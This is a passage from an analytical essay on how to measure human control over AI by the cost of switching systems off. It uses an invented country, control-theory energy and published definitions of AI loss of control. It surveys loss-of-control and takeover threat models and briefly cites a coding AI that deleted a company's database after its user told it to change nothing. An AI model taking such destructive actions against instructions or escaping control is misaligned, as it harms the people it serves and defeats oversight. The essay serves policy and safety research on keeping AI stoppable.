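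The simplest score is the inverse of the price of one outcome, or 1/K. If K is a percentage of a year's output, the supplier stop scores 10, the sector stop 0.5 and the general stop 0.04. This puts the stops in the right order, but the numbers mean little beyond that. As K approaches zero the score grows without limit, though a free off switch doesn't give anyone infinite control. The formula 1/(1 + K) keeps every score between 0 and 1, and gives the stops about 0.91, 0.33 and 0.04. The order is the same, but the supplier stop now scores less than three times as much as the sector stop instead of twenty times as much, and nothing about the country gives us a reason to prefer either formula.

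Another measure is reach, the set of outcomes the holder can bring about within a budget. With a budget of 1 percent of output, the invented government can use one of its three stops. With 5 percent it can use two, and with 30 percent all three.

| Stop | K (percent of a year's output) | 1/K | Budget of 1 percent | Budget of 5 percent | Budget of 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 0.1 | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
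| Sector | 2 | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| General | 25 | 0.04 | no | no | yes |

Reach is closer to what people usually mean by control, because a controller normally wants to be able to do more than one thing. It also shows at which budgets control is lost. Suppose the banks let their clerks go, and this raises the cost of the sector stop from 2 to 6 percent. The government's reach falls from two stops to one at a budget of 5 percent, but stays the same at 1 percent and at 30 percent. The clerks' departure therefore matters only to a government that would spend a moderate amount.

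Counting outcomes can exaggerate control when many of the outcomes are alike. If we listed the twenty suppliers separately, the government could use twenty different stops with a budget of 1 percent, but it wouldn't have twenty times as much control, because most of those stops are much alike. A better count gives more weight to outcomes that differ in ways people care about. One of the definitions that Riker examined, by the political scientist James March, allows this. It compares people's influence by how far they can narrow down what happens, and its formula uses "some measure" on the set of outcomes, so it doesn't have to treat them all as equal, though somebody still has to choose the weights.

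The third measure is the probability of success at each cost. It combines Dahl's probabilities with Harsanyi's costs and suits real countries better than the invented one, where every stop is certain to work. Suppose engineers can repair a faulty payments system only while it is switched off, and nobody knows how long they need. There is a 40 percent chance that they will finish by the time the stop has cost 1 percent of output, an 80 percent chance by 2 percent, and a 95 percent chance by 4 percent. If the fault had a 10 percent chance of clearing up without a stop, subtracting that chance, as Dahl does, gives the government a power of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.85 at the three costs.

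The odds measure is the most informative of the three, and the other two can be worked out from it. Anyone who accepts an 80 percent chance can read off a price of 2 percent. Repeating this for every outcome gives the government's reach within any budget. The measure also covers cases in which a high K makes the switch less likely to work, because the odds include the chance that ministers give in on the fourth day. Its drawback is that somebody has to estimate all these chances and losses, and estimating K alone is already hard.

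### Power today and power later

All three measures must specify a time. The philosopher David Braybrooke pointed out that, on Goldman's analysis, Richard Nixon already had the power in 1940 to nominate Warren Burger for Chief Justice in 1970, and a twelve-year-old boy might have the power to hit the first home run of the 1990 season. Braybrooke objected that Nixon and the boy may have had the ability to acquire these powers but did not have them yet. Goldman (1974), in *Power, time, and cost*, replied to this and to a separate criticism about the relation between power and cost.

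The same question arises for a government that could make its general stop cheaper. Suppose ministers could rebuild fallbacks by spending 1 percent of output a year for five years, after which the stop would cost 8 percent instead of 25. Do they already have an 8 percent stop? Braybrooke would say they have only the ability to acquire one, which seems right if a dangerous fault appears tomorrow.

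Still, the ability to acquire a cheaper stop is worth something. With a budget of 15 percent, the government cannot use the general stop this year, but it could in six years, when the fallbacks would cost 5 percent and the stop 8, for a total of 13. A schedule with dates can include both facts. Harsanyi was also right to count the cost of acquiring power, because the 8 percent leaves out what the government paid to make the stop cheaper.

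### Reachable at any price, and at what price

Engineers have a precise version of the dispute between yes-or-no and graded accounts. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, describes a very simple system with the equation

dx/dt = bu

Here x is the state of the system, such as the position of a valve, u is the push that the controller applies at each moment, and b is how strongly the system responds to a push. A system is controllable if some series of pushes can take it from any state to any other. This system is controllable unless b is zero, in which case pushing does nothing, because the controller can make up for even a very weak response by pushing harder.

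Engineers measure effort by squaring the push and adding up the squares over time, and they call the total the control energy. Suppose the controller has to move x from 0 to 1 in one unit of time. The pushes must add up to 1/b. Because of the squaring, brief, strong pushes use more energy than a steady one, so the minimum energy is 1/b², reached with a constant push of 1/b. That energy is 1 for b = 1, 100 for b = 0.1, and 10,000 for b = 0.01.

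So all three systems are fully controllable, but one takes 10,000 times as much energy to move as another. Controllability depends on whether a suitable push exists, not on how large it must be. A motor that could supply only 500 units of energy would move two of the systems but not the third. The possibility view of control resembles the test of whether b is zero, a graded account resembles the energy, and the threshold view resembles the motor's limit.

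Real systems have many variables that affect one another. Engineers write dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where A is a table of numbers describing these effects and B describes where the pushes enter. They then calculate the controllability Gramian, W, which adds up how strongly pushes can move the system in each direction before the deadline:

W = ∫ exp(At) B B′ exp(A′t) dt

The integral runs from zero to the deadline, and the prime marks a table with its rows and columns swapped. The least energy needed is d′W⁻¹d. *Controlling network dynamics* (2020) explains that d is the gap between the state the controller wants and the state the system would have reached without control. K uses a similar comparison. In the simple system, A is 0, B is b and the deadline is 1, so W is b². The gap is 1, so the formula again gives 1/b².

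If the Gramian W has an inverse, every state is reachable, and the size of that inverse determines the energy required. The energy also depends on the direction of the change, and *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) finds that it can vary dramatically. For instance, a system with two separate variables, one with b = 1 and the other with b = 0.01, is fully controllable, but if moving the first variable takes 1 unit of energy, moving the second the same distance takes 10,000. Similarly, a country may find it easy to change which company supplies its AI but very hard to do without AI.

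Researchers have found even larger differences in networks, where a controller pushes a few "driver nodes" directly and the effects spread along the links. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) reports that the energy needed for the most difficult change grows as e^N with one driver node and as e^(N/D) with several, where N is the number of nodes and D is the number of drivers. For 20 nodes, ignoring constants, this gives about 485 million with one driver and 148 with four. If the controller can push every node directly, the energy grows more slowly than the network. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) first works out the smallest number of drivers that gives full control, then separately calculates the energy that control would take.

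According to *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016), the energy needed to control a network falls exponentially as the number of nodes to be controlled shrinks, so controlling even a large part of a network takes much less energy than controlling the whole. These are averages, and *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that individual cases vary widely. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) attributes much of the variation to a few targets farthest from any driver node, which account for most of the energy. A stop might work similarly, with most of the loss coming from a few hospital wards that nobody can run without AI.

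Control also takes less energy when the controller has more time, up to a point. In the simple system, doubling the time available halves the energy. In networks where disturbances die away by themselves, *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* finds that the energy soon settles at a level above zero, however much time the controller has. Phasing out an AI system over several years would probably be less of a burden than switching it off overnight, but some burden might remain however long the phase-out lasted.

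The comparison with energy has limits. Control energy measures the controller's effort, whereas K is mostly damage to other people. The squaring is also a choice, and without it the three simple systems would score 1, 10 and 100, in the same order but much closer together. The exponential results come from simplified equations, so they give no reason to expect K to grow exponentially as a country adopts more AI. The comparison still shows that an outcome can be possible in principle but require great effort or do great damage in practice, and a complete description includes both facts.

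This partly supports Riker's decision to leave Harsanyi in a footnote, because taking energy into account does not change the test for controllability. Engineers use the word "controllable" only for the yes-or-no property. But they would not build anything based on that test alone, and *Controlling network dynamics* recommends estimating the energy before trying to control a network in practice.

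### When the costs do not add up

A schedule needs a scale of costs, but K includes lives as well as output. All the scores above for the general stop count only output. Baldwin describes a similar problem with power. If A can get B to play the piano, and B can get A to rake the yard, nobody can say which has more power, because power has no common unit like money.

The best reply is to count each kind of loss separately. Suppose that stopping the payments AI would reduce output by 2 percent and cause no deaths, while stopping the hospital AI would reduce output by 0.5 percent and cause 300 deaths. The general stop would reduce output by 25 percent and cause 5,000 deaths. A government willing to accept losses of up to 5 percent of output and 100 lives can stop the payments AI but not the hospital AI. One willing to accept up to 1 percent and 1,000 lives can stop the hospital AI but not the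 payments AI. We can't say which of these two stops is less harmful without weighing lives against output, but the general stop is worse than either on both measures.

So a graded account cannot give every case a single score, because some capacities cannot be ranked against each other, but it can still rank others. It is hard to say whether a man with a bad back is healthier than a man who is going deaf, but both are healthier than a man with both conditions. Baldwin also points out that people exchange favours, or advice for approval, without a common unit. Ministers can likewise choose between two stops without one, though they may find the choice hard to explain.

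### What a score can hide

People often need to know whether a country has enough control for some purpose, and they can't learn this from a score. A regulator who hears that a hospital's control over its AI is 0.4 still doesn't know whether to order the hospital to keep paper records. The score may also average over a sudden jump in losses. A hospital might manage well on paper for two days, then run short of drugs on the third, when its losses become ten times as high. An average over the week would hide the most important fact, that staff have two days to repair the system.

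A schedule that lists the cost of each day shows the jump, which is a reason not to reduce the schedule to one number. The regulator can then pick a limit and check which hospitals meet it. Like the legal age of adulthood, the limit is a rule for making decisions, and a stricter one would not change how much control any hospital has. Ministers may have no time to study a schedule in an emergency, so there is good reason to set some limits in advance.

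### Who chooses the budget

The hardest problem for the graded account is that choosing a budget can bring back the threshold it was supposed to avoid. With a budget of 5 percent, the invented government can use two stops but not the third. The threshold view gives the same result if its limit is 5 percent, so choosing the budget seems to be the same as choosing the threshold.

A defender of the graded account can answer by considering every budget at once. When the cost of the sector stop rises from 2 to 6 percent, the government's reach shrinks at all budgets from 2 percent up to 6 and grows at none. We can therefore conclude that it has less control than before without choosing a budget. On the threshold view, we can't conclude this without setting a limit, and if the limit is 10 percent, the government's control hasn't changed.

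This answer fails when two schedules cross. Suppose that in a neighbouring country the supplier stop costs 0.5 percent, the sector stop 4 percent and the general stop 10 percent. With a budget of 3 percent, the invented country can use two stops and its neighbour only one. With 15 percent, the neighbour can use all three and the invented country only two. Which country has more control depends on the budget, and the defender should admit that somebody has to choose that budget.

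The choice need not be arbitrary, because there is usually a harm that people want to be able to stop. The invented country is better placed to stop faults that would destroy 3 percent of output, and its neighbour is better placed to stop disasters that would destroy 15 percent. The budget then depends on the stakes, as it did in the most natural version of the threshold, but without the same strange result. When the damage from the AI rises, the schedule does not change. Leaving aside deterrence, where a threat may work without being carried out, the government has the same control as before and a much better reason to use it.

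## How definitions of losing control over AI treat cost

A definition of losing control can include the cost of using control that people still have, or the cost of regaining control they have lost. Writers on AI policy mostly deal with the second cost or leave cost out altogether, so their definitions don't always fit the invented country, where every switch works and no system has escaped.

### "No clear path" and "extremely costly"

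The most widely reviewed definition is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for governments by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). In its loss-of-control scenarios, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead ended its definition "with no clear path to regaining control", as did the 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research.

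A case can fit one of the two endings without fitting the other. In one example, a faulty AI has spread through every bank in a country, and engineers know that they can remove it by closing all the banks for a month and rebuilding their computers. The path is clear, but taking it would be ruinous. In another, an AI has copied itself onto a single machine, and nobody knows how to find it, though deleting it would be easy and harmless once it was found. There is no clear path in this case, even though regaining control may turn out to be easy.

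| Way back to control | "No clear path" (2025) | "Extremely costly or impossible" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None exists | lost | lost |
| Known but ruinous | unclear | lost |
| Unknown, perhaps cheap | lost | unclear |
| Known and cheap | not lost | not lost |

The newer wording definitely includes the banks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the older wording didn't settle whether such cases count, because regaining control could be extremely difficult and costly but still possible. They still thought it most natural to include these cases. If most readers did the same, the new wording only makes explicit what they had already assumed.

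Like the threshold view, the 2026 definition gives a yes-or-no answer and needs a limit on cost. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for "extremely" and do not say whether the limit should rise with the harm at stake.

### Getting control back and still having it

The 2026 definition has two conditions, and cost appears only in the second. The cost of regaining control matters only if the systems are already outside anyone's control. In the invented country, the systems do what their operators ask and all three stops work, so the first condition doesn't seem to be met. By this definition, the country has not lost control, even though the general stop would cost 25 percent of a year's output.

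Someone who holds the threshold view could object that a system too costly for anyone to stop is already outside anyone's control, and so meets the first condition too. The definition cannot settle this, because it leaves "control" undefined.

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues limit their discussion to "active" loss of control and set aside "passive" loss, in which people undermine their own control by relying too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions of society. The invented country has the passive kind. They cover part of this problem under risks to human autonomy, where they cite a study of clinicians who became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. Such a loss of skill could make it harder for a hospital to manage without AI, but that discussion is mainly about people's judgement and independence, not the cost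 of a shutdown.

Whether people have control is a separate question from how hard it would be to get it back. If you are locked out of your house, you are locked out whether the locksmith charges $50 or $5,000, though a higher price makes the problem more serious. It would be odd to call someone who still has the keys locked out because a locksmith would be expensive.

On this definition, a high K does not take away control, but it determines in advance whether the next failure will count as a loss of control. If the AI in the invented country escaped ordinary control, the general stop might be the only way to regain it, at a cost of 25 percent. With good fallbacks, ending the same failure might cost 1 percent, and it would not count as a loss of control in the 2026 sense.

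The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to the question of having control. Stix and colleagues report that it describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which does not mention cost. A defender of the possibility view would conclude that the invented government keeps its ability to shut models down at any K. A defender of the threshold view would reply that people can't "reliably" do what is too costly for them to do.

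### Three degrees measured in dollars

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition that officials could act on, so they looked at what researchers describe when they write about losing control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- Deviation is an event that does some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
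- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, possibly at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

They don't regard deviation as a loss of control. One of their examples of deviation is a coding AI that deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. They separate deviation from bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to identify national-level events. Eight of their 12 scenarios fall in the bounded category, and the other four end in extinction.

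These categories are based on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more of it. Persistence should therefore reflect the cost of stopping the AI.

But Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a proxy for both scales, and they use the same estimate twice. Their reasoning is that events that are harder to interrupt last longer and so do more damage, as longer blackouts do. They convert the damage into a score from 0 to 100:

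score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores 62. Each scenario's severity score equals its persistence score, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line and the graph effectively has only one dimension. According to the paper, severity and persistence need not be equal in general but are close to equal in these scenarios.

The proxy fails when people let a small harm continue because stopping it would be worse. Suppose the invented country has an annual output of $1 trillion, and a fault shared by all its AI systems does $1 billion of damage a year. That scores 61, which makes the fault a deviation, a category Stix and colleagues describe as simple to stop at low or no cost. But if the general stop is the only way to end the fault, ending it would cost $250 billion, which would score 77. The fault is low in severity but high in persistence,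 and a single damage figure cannot show both.

The taxonomy also excludes human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues consider too uncertain for their method. They still warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when people lost control. Dependence on AI seems likely to be such a problem, because it can grow for years before causing any measurable damage.

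### Costly and impossible cases need different plans

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 definition and treats its two cases separately. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If it would be impossible, such a plan can't help, so the useful work must be done earlier. For example, engineers could give people a physical way to shut down energy supplies quickly. Gruetzemacher aims to turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

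A country that succeeded in this would be much safer because it would have gained a way to survive. Under the 2026 definition, however, it would lose control in a given scenario both before and after the work. Only the reason would change, from recovery being impossible to recovery being extremely costly. Even people who want to call both cases a loss of control therefore have a practical reason to keep them separate.

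In Gruetzemacher's account, a serious incident does damage of its own, and the attempt to contain it does further damage, which is K. The least drastic measures against a hostile AI are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, followed by shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. In the most drastic, governments shut off power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent existential damage. Gruetzemacher notes that losing power infrastructure could directly affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

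For this reason, a second kind of resilience would protect people from the effects of the containment measures, through backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine. Leaders who know that a shutdown would do manageable harm are more likely to order one when they need it.

A shutdown that would certainly work but that no government would order is hard to classify. An engineer would call it costly, but someone predicting how the incident will end might as well call it impossible. Gruetzemacher comes close to the second view by counting it as "accidental" loss of control if people become overdependent on AI for a long time and lose their survival skills, or if they cannot decide collectively to switch it off. Bengio and colleagues' footnote seems to exclude such cases, so Gruetzemacher applies the same definition more broadly than they do. The two examples also have different remedies,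 since overdependent people need fallbacks and people who can't agree need a better way to reach a decision.

### What a government can do and what it will do

Chin and colleagues define control as setting and reliably achieving attainable goals, and are concerned with having it rather than regaining it. They add that the goals must not be a "foregone conclusion". Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, for example, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Similarly, if ministers in the invented country would never stop its embedded AI, it will keep running whatever they decide, so the fact that it is running as they wish doesn't show that they control it.

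Chin and colleagues say that control is not binary, for two reasons. People can lose control at one level and keep it at another, as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. Also, one group may be in control while another in the same situation is not. Neither reason is about control weakening as it becomes more costly to use. Their formal version of the definition gives a yes-or-no answer for any single goal and any system for achieving it.

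Cost can still produce degrees of control if people include it in their goals. The invented government can achieve "payments AI off, with a loss of at most 3 percent of output" but not "all AI off, with a loss of at most 10 percent". If K for stopping all AI fell to 8 percent, it could achieve both. The government either can or can't achieve each goal, but it can achieve more of them as K falls. A graded account that measures control by the range of goals people can achieve works in the same way.

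Chin and colleagues also have a more direct way to deal with a stop that nobody would use. They borrow the idea of "variety" from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who argued that a system can stay on course only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. They distinguish two kinds:

- Intrinsic variety is what a system can do.
- Effective variety is what it will do, given how it makes decisions.

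Chin and colleagues read Ashby's law as being about effective variety, the range of responses a controller can actually use. For example, a boiler may be powerful enough to heat a house in a blizzard, but if the installer has set it never to run at full power, the house will still get cold.

If ministers in the invented country would never order the general stop, the stop adds to the government's intrinsic variety but not to its effective variety. They can handle faults in one supplier or one sector, but they have no response to a fault that only the general stop would end. On this account, they are not in control when such a fault occurs, even though the switch works.

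The general stop still counts among ministers' effective responses if they would order it to prevent a loss of 40 percent of output, even if no such danger ever arises. An automatic circuit-breaker of the kind Gruetzemacher recommends for accidental incidents could also add to effective variety, since it acts before ministers can hesitate.

The distinction explains why a very expensive switch can feel like no control. But it has the same weakness as the threshold view, because a reckless government has more effective variety than a careful one facing the same K. A defender of the possibility view would say that the careful government has the same power but chooses not to use it. Chin and colleagues can accept this and still point out that the fault will continue.

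### Losing influence while keeping the switch

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is about people losing control in small steps. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, AI could change the economy, culture and states so that each drifts away from human preferences, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This loss is a matter of degree, and Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment.

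K is only part of that problem. In Emerson's terms, people may come to depend more on institutions that run on AI, while those institutions depend less on people's work. Lowering K helps whoever can order the stop, who may not be the public. Citizens of the invented country could lose influence even if K became low for the general stop, because the officials who control it might have less reason to listen to them.

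Andrew Critch and David Krueger take almost the opposite approach in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and if that transformation would be "unstoppable". This means that no group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should.

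On this definition, then, neither the need for agreement nor a high K makes an AI's effects unstoppable. If everyone could end the transformation by accepting a loss of 25 percent, it would be stoppable and the AI would not be prepotent. Taken literally, the same holds if stopping it would kill most of the people who agreed to do so. This is the possibility view applied to humanity as a whole. The definition is also useful because, unlike most discussions of off switches, it requires that people be able to stop the AI's effect on the world. Switching off every machine would not be enough if the damage continued.

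Sienicki and Sienicki, who hold that effective control can weaken while formal authority remains, come closest to treating the cost of a stop as part of present control. In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, they ask whether people who have delegated work to AI could reverse this in practice, since a nominal right to do so is not enough. They then list six things that affect the capacity to intervene:

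- whether people can locate the process they need to stop
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether someone has effective authority to act
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the relevant parts
- how much important functions depend on it
- whether independent fallbacks are available

The last two largely determine K, while the others mostly determine whether an attempt would succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki combine all six in one function but give no formula or weights. Intervention capacity in their sense can therefore weaken when the invented hospitals abandon their paper procedures, even though every switch works as well as before. They also warn that a backup can make things worse. A hospital that keeps a second copy of its AI in reserve can keep running if a server breaks, but if the fault is in the AI itself, staff have two copies to stop and still have no fallback.

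### A legal duty to provide a stop

Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to whether people can shut an AI system off than to what happens after they do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some that help run electricity, gas and water supplies. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, decide not to use them, override their output, or interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

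The phrase "safe state" could bear on K, but it describes the system, not the service that depends on it. Software that chooses which power stations run each minute might halt safely by sending no more commands, but the grid would still need somebody to make those choices. Article 14 does not require the grid operator to have enough trained staff to do that, or limit the loss that pressing the stop button may cause. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as one way to make a system robust, and a second copy of the same software might be enough.

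The duty also falls mainly on developers, who are poorly placed to reduce K. A software company can install a stop button, but it can't make a hospital keep paper records or stop a bank from letting its clerks go. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 also requires developers of the most advanced AI to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. A hospital that gives up its last fallback has not had an incident, so this kind of duty would not bring the change to anyone's attention.

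Researchers often treat society's resilience and the ability to interrupt AI as separate subjects. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) lists societal resilience as one of its four main areas of research, while "interruptibility" is one of ten principles in a companion report on AI agents. A regulator could address both by requiring organisations that use embedded AI to rehearse stopping it. The 2026 safety report mentions "reliance drills", in which organisations check whether their employees have come to rely too much on AI. If a hospital switched off its AI for one planned night a year and worked on paper until morning, it would find out whether the off switch works and whether the wards can manage without the system.

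## What an expensive stop can and cannot steer

Suppose all the AI systems in the invented country share a fault. Engineers can repair it while the systems run, but it will destroy 10 percent of a year's output before they finish. If the general stop were the only faster way to end the fault, sensible ministers would put up with the fault, because the country would lose 25 percent of a year's output by using the stop.

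### Harm that is cheaper to endure

Let H be the harm that will happen if nobody acts, and q the chance that the stop prevents it. A holder who weighs costs uses the stop only if

q × H > K

which is the same as H > K/q. The chance q can be below 1 even though every switch in the invented country works, because turning the machines off may not end the damage. The fault might already have corrupted the banks' records, for example. If q is 0.8 and K is 25 percent of a year's output, H has to exceed 25/0.8, or 31.25 percent. Anything up to that level is tolerated harm, meaning harm too small to justify the cost of stopping it, which a rational holder of the power therefore leaves uncorrected.

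The general stop is still valuable in a disaster. If the AI were about to destroy a full year's output, using the stop would cut the expected loss from 100 percent of that output to 45 percent. The stop itself would account for 25 percent, and the one-in-five chance of losing the full year's output anyway would add 20. Like home insurance with a very large deductible, the stop protects against disasters but is no use against small losses.

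Halving K to 12.5 percent would halve the limit to about 15.6 percent, and a rehearsal that raised q from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the limit from 50 to 31.25 percent without changing K. The limit on tolerated harm gives the graded account a more useful scale than 1/K, because ministers can use it to see which faults they will have to live with. Smaller stops matter so much because, with the same q, the sector stop is worth using against any harm above 2.5 percent and the supplier stop against any harm above 0.125 percent. The large gap therefore affects only faults that the smaller stops can't end.

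H has to include all future harm, and ministers may forget this. A fault that destroys 3 percent of output a year will destroy 33 percent over 11 years, which is more than the 31.25 percent needed to justify one general stop to repair it. But a government that looks only a year ahead will compare 3 percent with 31.25 percent each year, so it will never order the stop.

### When dependence outgrows the harm

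So far K has stayed the same while ministers decide. If dependence on AI is growing, K rises as they wait, and the harm may rise too. In a simple model, the harm at stake after t years is t percent of a year's output. K starts at 5 percent in two countries and rises by half a point a year in one and two points a year in the other. In both countries, the stop is certain to end the harm, so q is 1.

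| Year | Harm at stake (t) | K if dependence grows slowly (5 + 0.5t) | K if dependence grows fast (5 + 2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 45 |
| 40 | 40 | 25 | 85 |

In the slow country, the harm reaches K in year 10, and the stop is worth using from then on. In the fast country, the harm grows but never reaches K. By year 40, the AI there threatens to destroy 40 percent of a year's output, but the government is still right to leave it running.

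More generally, if K rises by g points a year, the stop becomes worth using after 5/(1 − g) years, as long as g is below 1. The wait is 10 years when g is 0.5, 50 years when it is 0.9, and 500 years when it is 0.99. If dependence grows slightly faster, a stop that ministers would have used within their careers can therefore become one that nobody will ever use.

Harm and dependence may well grow together, because each organisation has its own reasons to adopt AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts an equation for how people get locked into a technology. The benefit to each user when n others have adopted AI is

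U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

where P is the AI's success rate, C is the effort of using it, and r is what each further adopter adds by making it easier to work together. P falls as n rises, since errors go unnoticed and people lose the skill to check the results. Suppose that C is 1, r is 0.005, and P falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as a hundred hospitals adopt the same system. Each hospital's benefit still rises from about 0.9 to 1.2. The AI makes three times as many mistakes as it did at the start, and every hospital is better off using it than the early adopters were. The equation leaves out the cost of going back, which no single hospital has much reason to consider.

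The model's conclusion that the harm never catches up with K in the fast country depends on K rising in a straight line forever. If K levelled off at 45 in year 20, because there was no more work to hand over to AI, the harm would catch up in year 45. The rise isn't inevitable either. Besides fallbacks, Sienicki and Sienicki mention retained expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make an interruption cheaper. In the model, this kind of work would help a great deal if it slowed the rise in K from two points a year to half a point.

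The model also assumes that ministers consider only the current harm. With perfect foresight, they would repair the fault in year 0, when the stop costs 5 percent, instead of paying 10 percent in year 10 or suffering 20 percent in year 20. But in year 0 the AI has done no harm, and ministers can't be sure that it ever will.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a harm of 20 percent will appear in year 20, and no harm otherwise. Stopping now costs 5 percent. Waiting in the fast country costs 4 percent on average, because by year 20 the stop will be too expensive to use. If ministers could keep K, the cost of stopping, at 5 percent by spending 1 percent on fallbacks, they would pay the 5 percent only if the harm appeared, and their average total cost would be 2 percent. Keeping the stop cheap and waiting is therefore the best of the three plans.

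Economists call this advantage "quasi-option value." *Metis AI* (2026) explains that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, staying able to act differently as new information arrives has value. Letting the last trained clerks go is a decision of this kind. The same reasoning can also count against an early stop if a country that switched its AI off would find it hard to switch it on again.

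### Steering by threat

A stop often has an effect even when nobody uses it, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. A shopkeeper who could call the police may never need to, because thieves know that she could. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described a theory of deterrence as a theory of the skilful non-use of military force, and observed that a successful threat is one that nobody carries out. If the invented government can steer by threat, it incurs K only when the threat fails, so K might hardly matter.

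Suppose one company runs all the country's AI and could repair the fault that will destroy 10 percent of output. The repair would cost the company $1 billion, and a general stop would cost it $30 billion. The government tells the company to make the repair or face a general stop. If the company believes the threat, it will make the repair at once. The government will have corrected a harm far below the 31.25 percent limit, and the country will have lost nothing.

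But the company has little reason to believe the threat. If it refuses, ministers will face the same choice as before, between losing 25 percent for an 80 percent chance of saving 10, and putting up with the fault. The company can work out in advance that they will put up with the fault, so it ignores the threat. Game theorists call a set of plans "subgame perfect" if everyone would still want to carry out their part when the time came. The government's plan fails this test for any harm below 31.25 percent. A plain threat is believable only when ministers would be willing to use the stop anyway. It can therefore spare them from having to use the stop against disasters, but it does not reduce the harm they tolerate.

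The United States had this problem during the Cold War. According to *Credible Commitments*, many Europeans and Americans doubted that the country would fight a nuclear war with the Soviet Union over Western Europe. Stationing American troops there made the threat more believable, because an invading army would have to kill tens of thousands of them, and the United States would then be very unlikely to stay out. The invented government could similarly pass a law that triggers the general stop automatically if the company misses a deadline. The country would gain 10 points of output if the company gave in and lose 17 if it didn't, since the stop would reduce output by 25 points but save 8 on average. The law would be worth passing only if the company had at least a 63 percent chance of giving in.

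Schelling's more original answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Someone in a rowing boat with you says he will drown you both unless you row. You don't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, you may well pick up the oars, because the boat could capsize even though neither of you wants it to. He only has to be willing to run some risk of drowning.

The invented government could put pressure on the company by ordering engineers to disconnect its data centres from one another during working hours. Suppose this has a 4 percent chance of bringing down every system in the country, causing the same losses as a general stop without repairing the fault. A 4 percent risk of losing 25 points is an average loss of 1 point. Since the fault will cause a loss of 10 points, the risk is worth taking if there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the company will give in.

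The risk must also be large enough to frighten the company. Schelling worked out the minimum for a case where the other side gains 1 by refusing and loses X if the punishment happens. The other side does better to give in once the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). If X is 30, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3.2 percent, so a 4 percent chance is enough. In Schelling's view, chance makes it possible to divide a threat that is otherwise "too large and indivisible", much as a judge might reduce a fine.

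This is a strong objection to the idea that tolerated harm is beyond the government's reach, but K still matters. If K were 50 percent, a 4 percent risk would mean an average loss of 2 points instead of 1. Ministers willing to lose only 1 point on average would have to cut the risk to 2 percent, and the company would then do better to refuse.

The tactic is also hard to use. Nobody can set the risk of a national collapse at exactly 4 percent. If the company holds out and the government runs that risk every week, the chance of a collapse reaches 50 percent after 17 weeks. The threat works only because ministers can't fully decide whether the collapse happens, so they gain influence over the company by giving up some control over the stop.

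### What nuclear threats have achieved

Few powers would be more ruinous to use than nuclear weapons, so they are a good test of whether a power gives less control when using it would do its holder more harm. If it does, nuclear weapons should be a poor way to get other countries to change what they are doing. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 "compellent" threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened it with force. They found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. They argued that these threats work better when the state making them could seize what it wants, or could carry them out with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons help with neither.

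*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the two scholars' later book, gives success rates of 20 percent for nuclear states and 32 percent for other states. States with the only nuclear weapons in a dispute succeeded just 16 percent of the time. The book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), adds that nuclear states do not manipulate risk in the way strategists of the 1960s expected. This is evidence against Schelling's tactic as a description of what governments do, but not against its logic.

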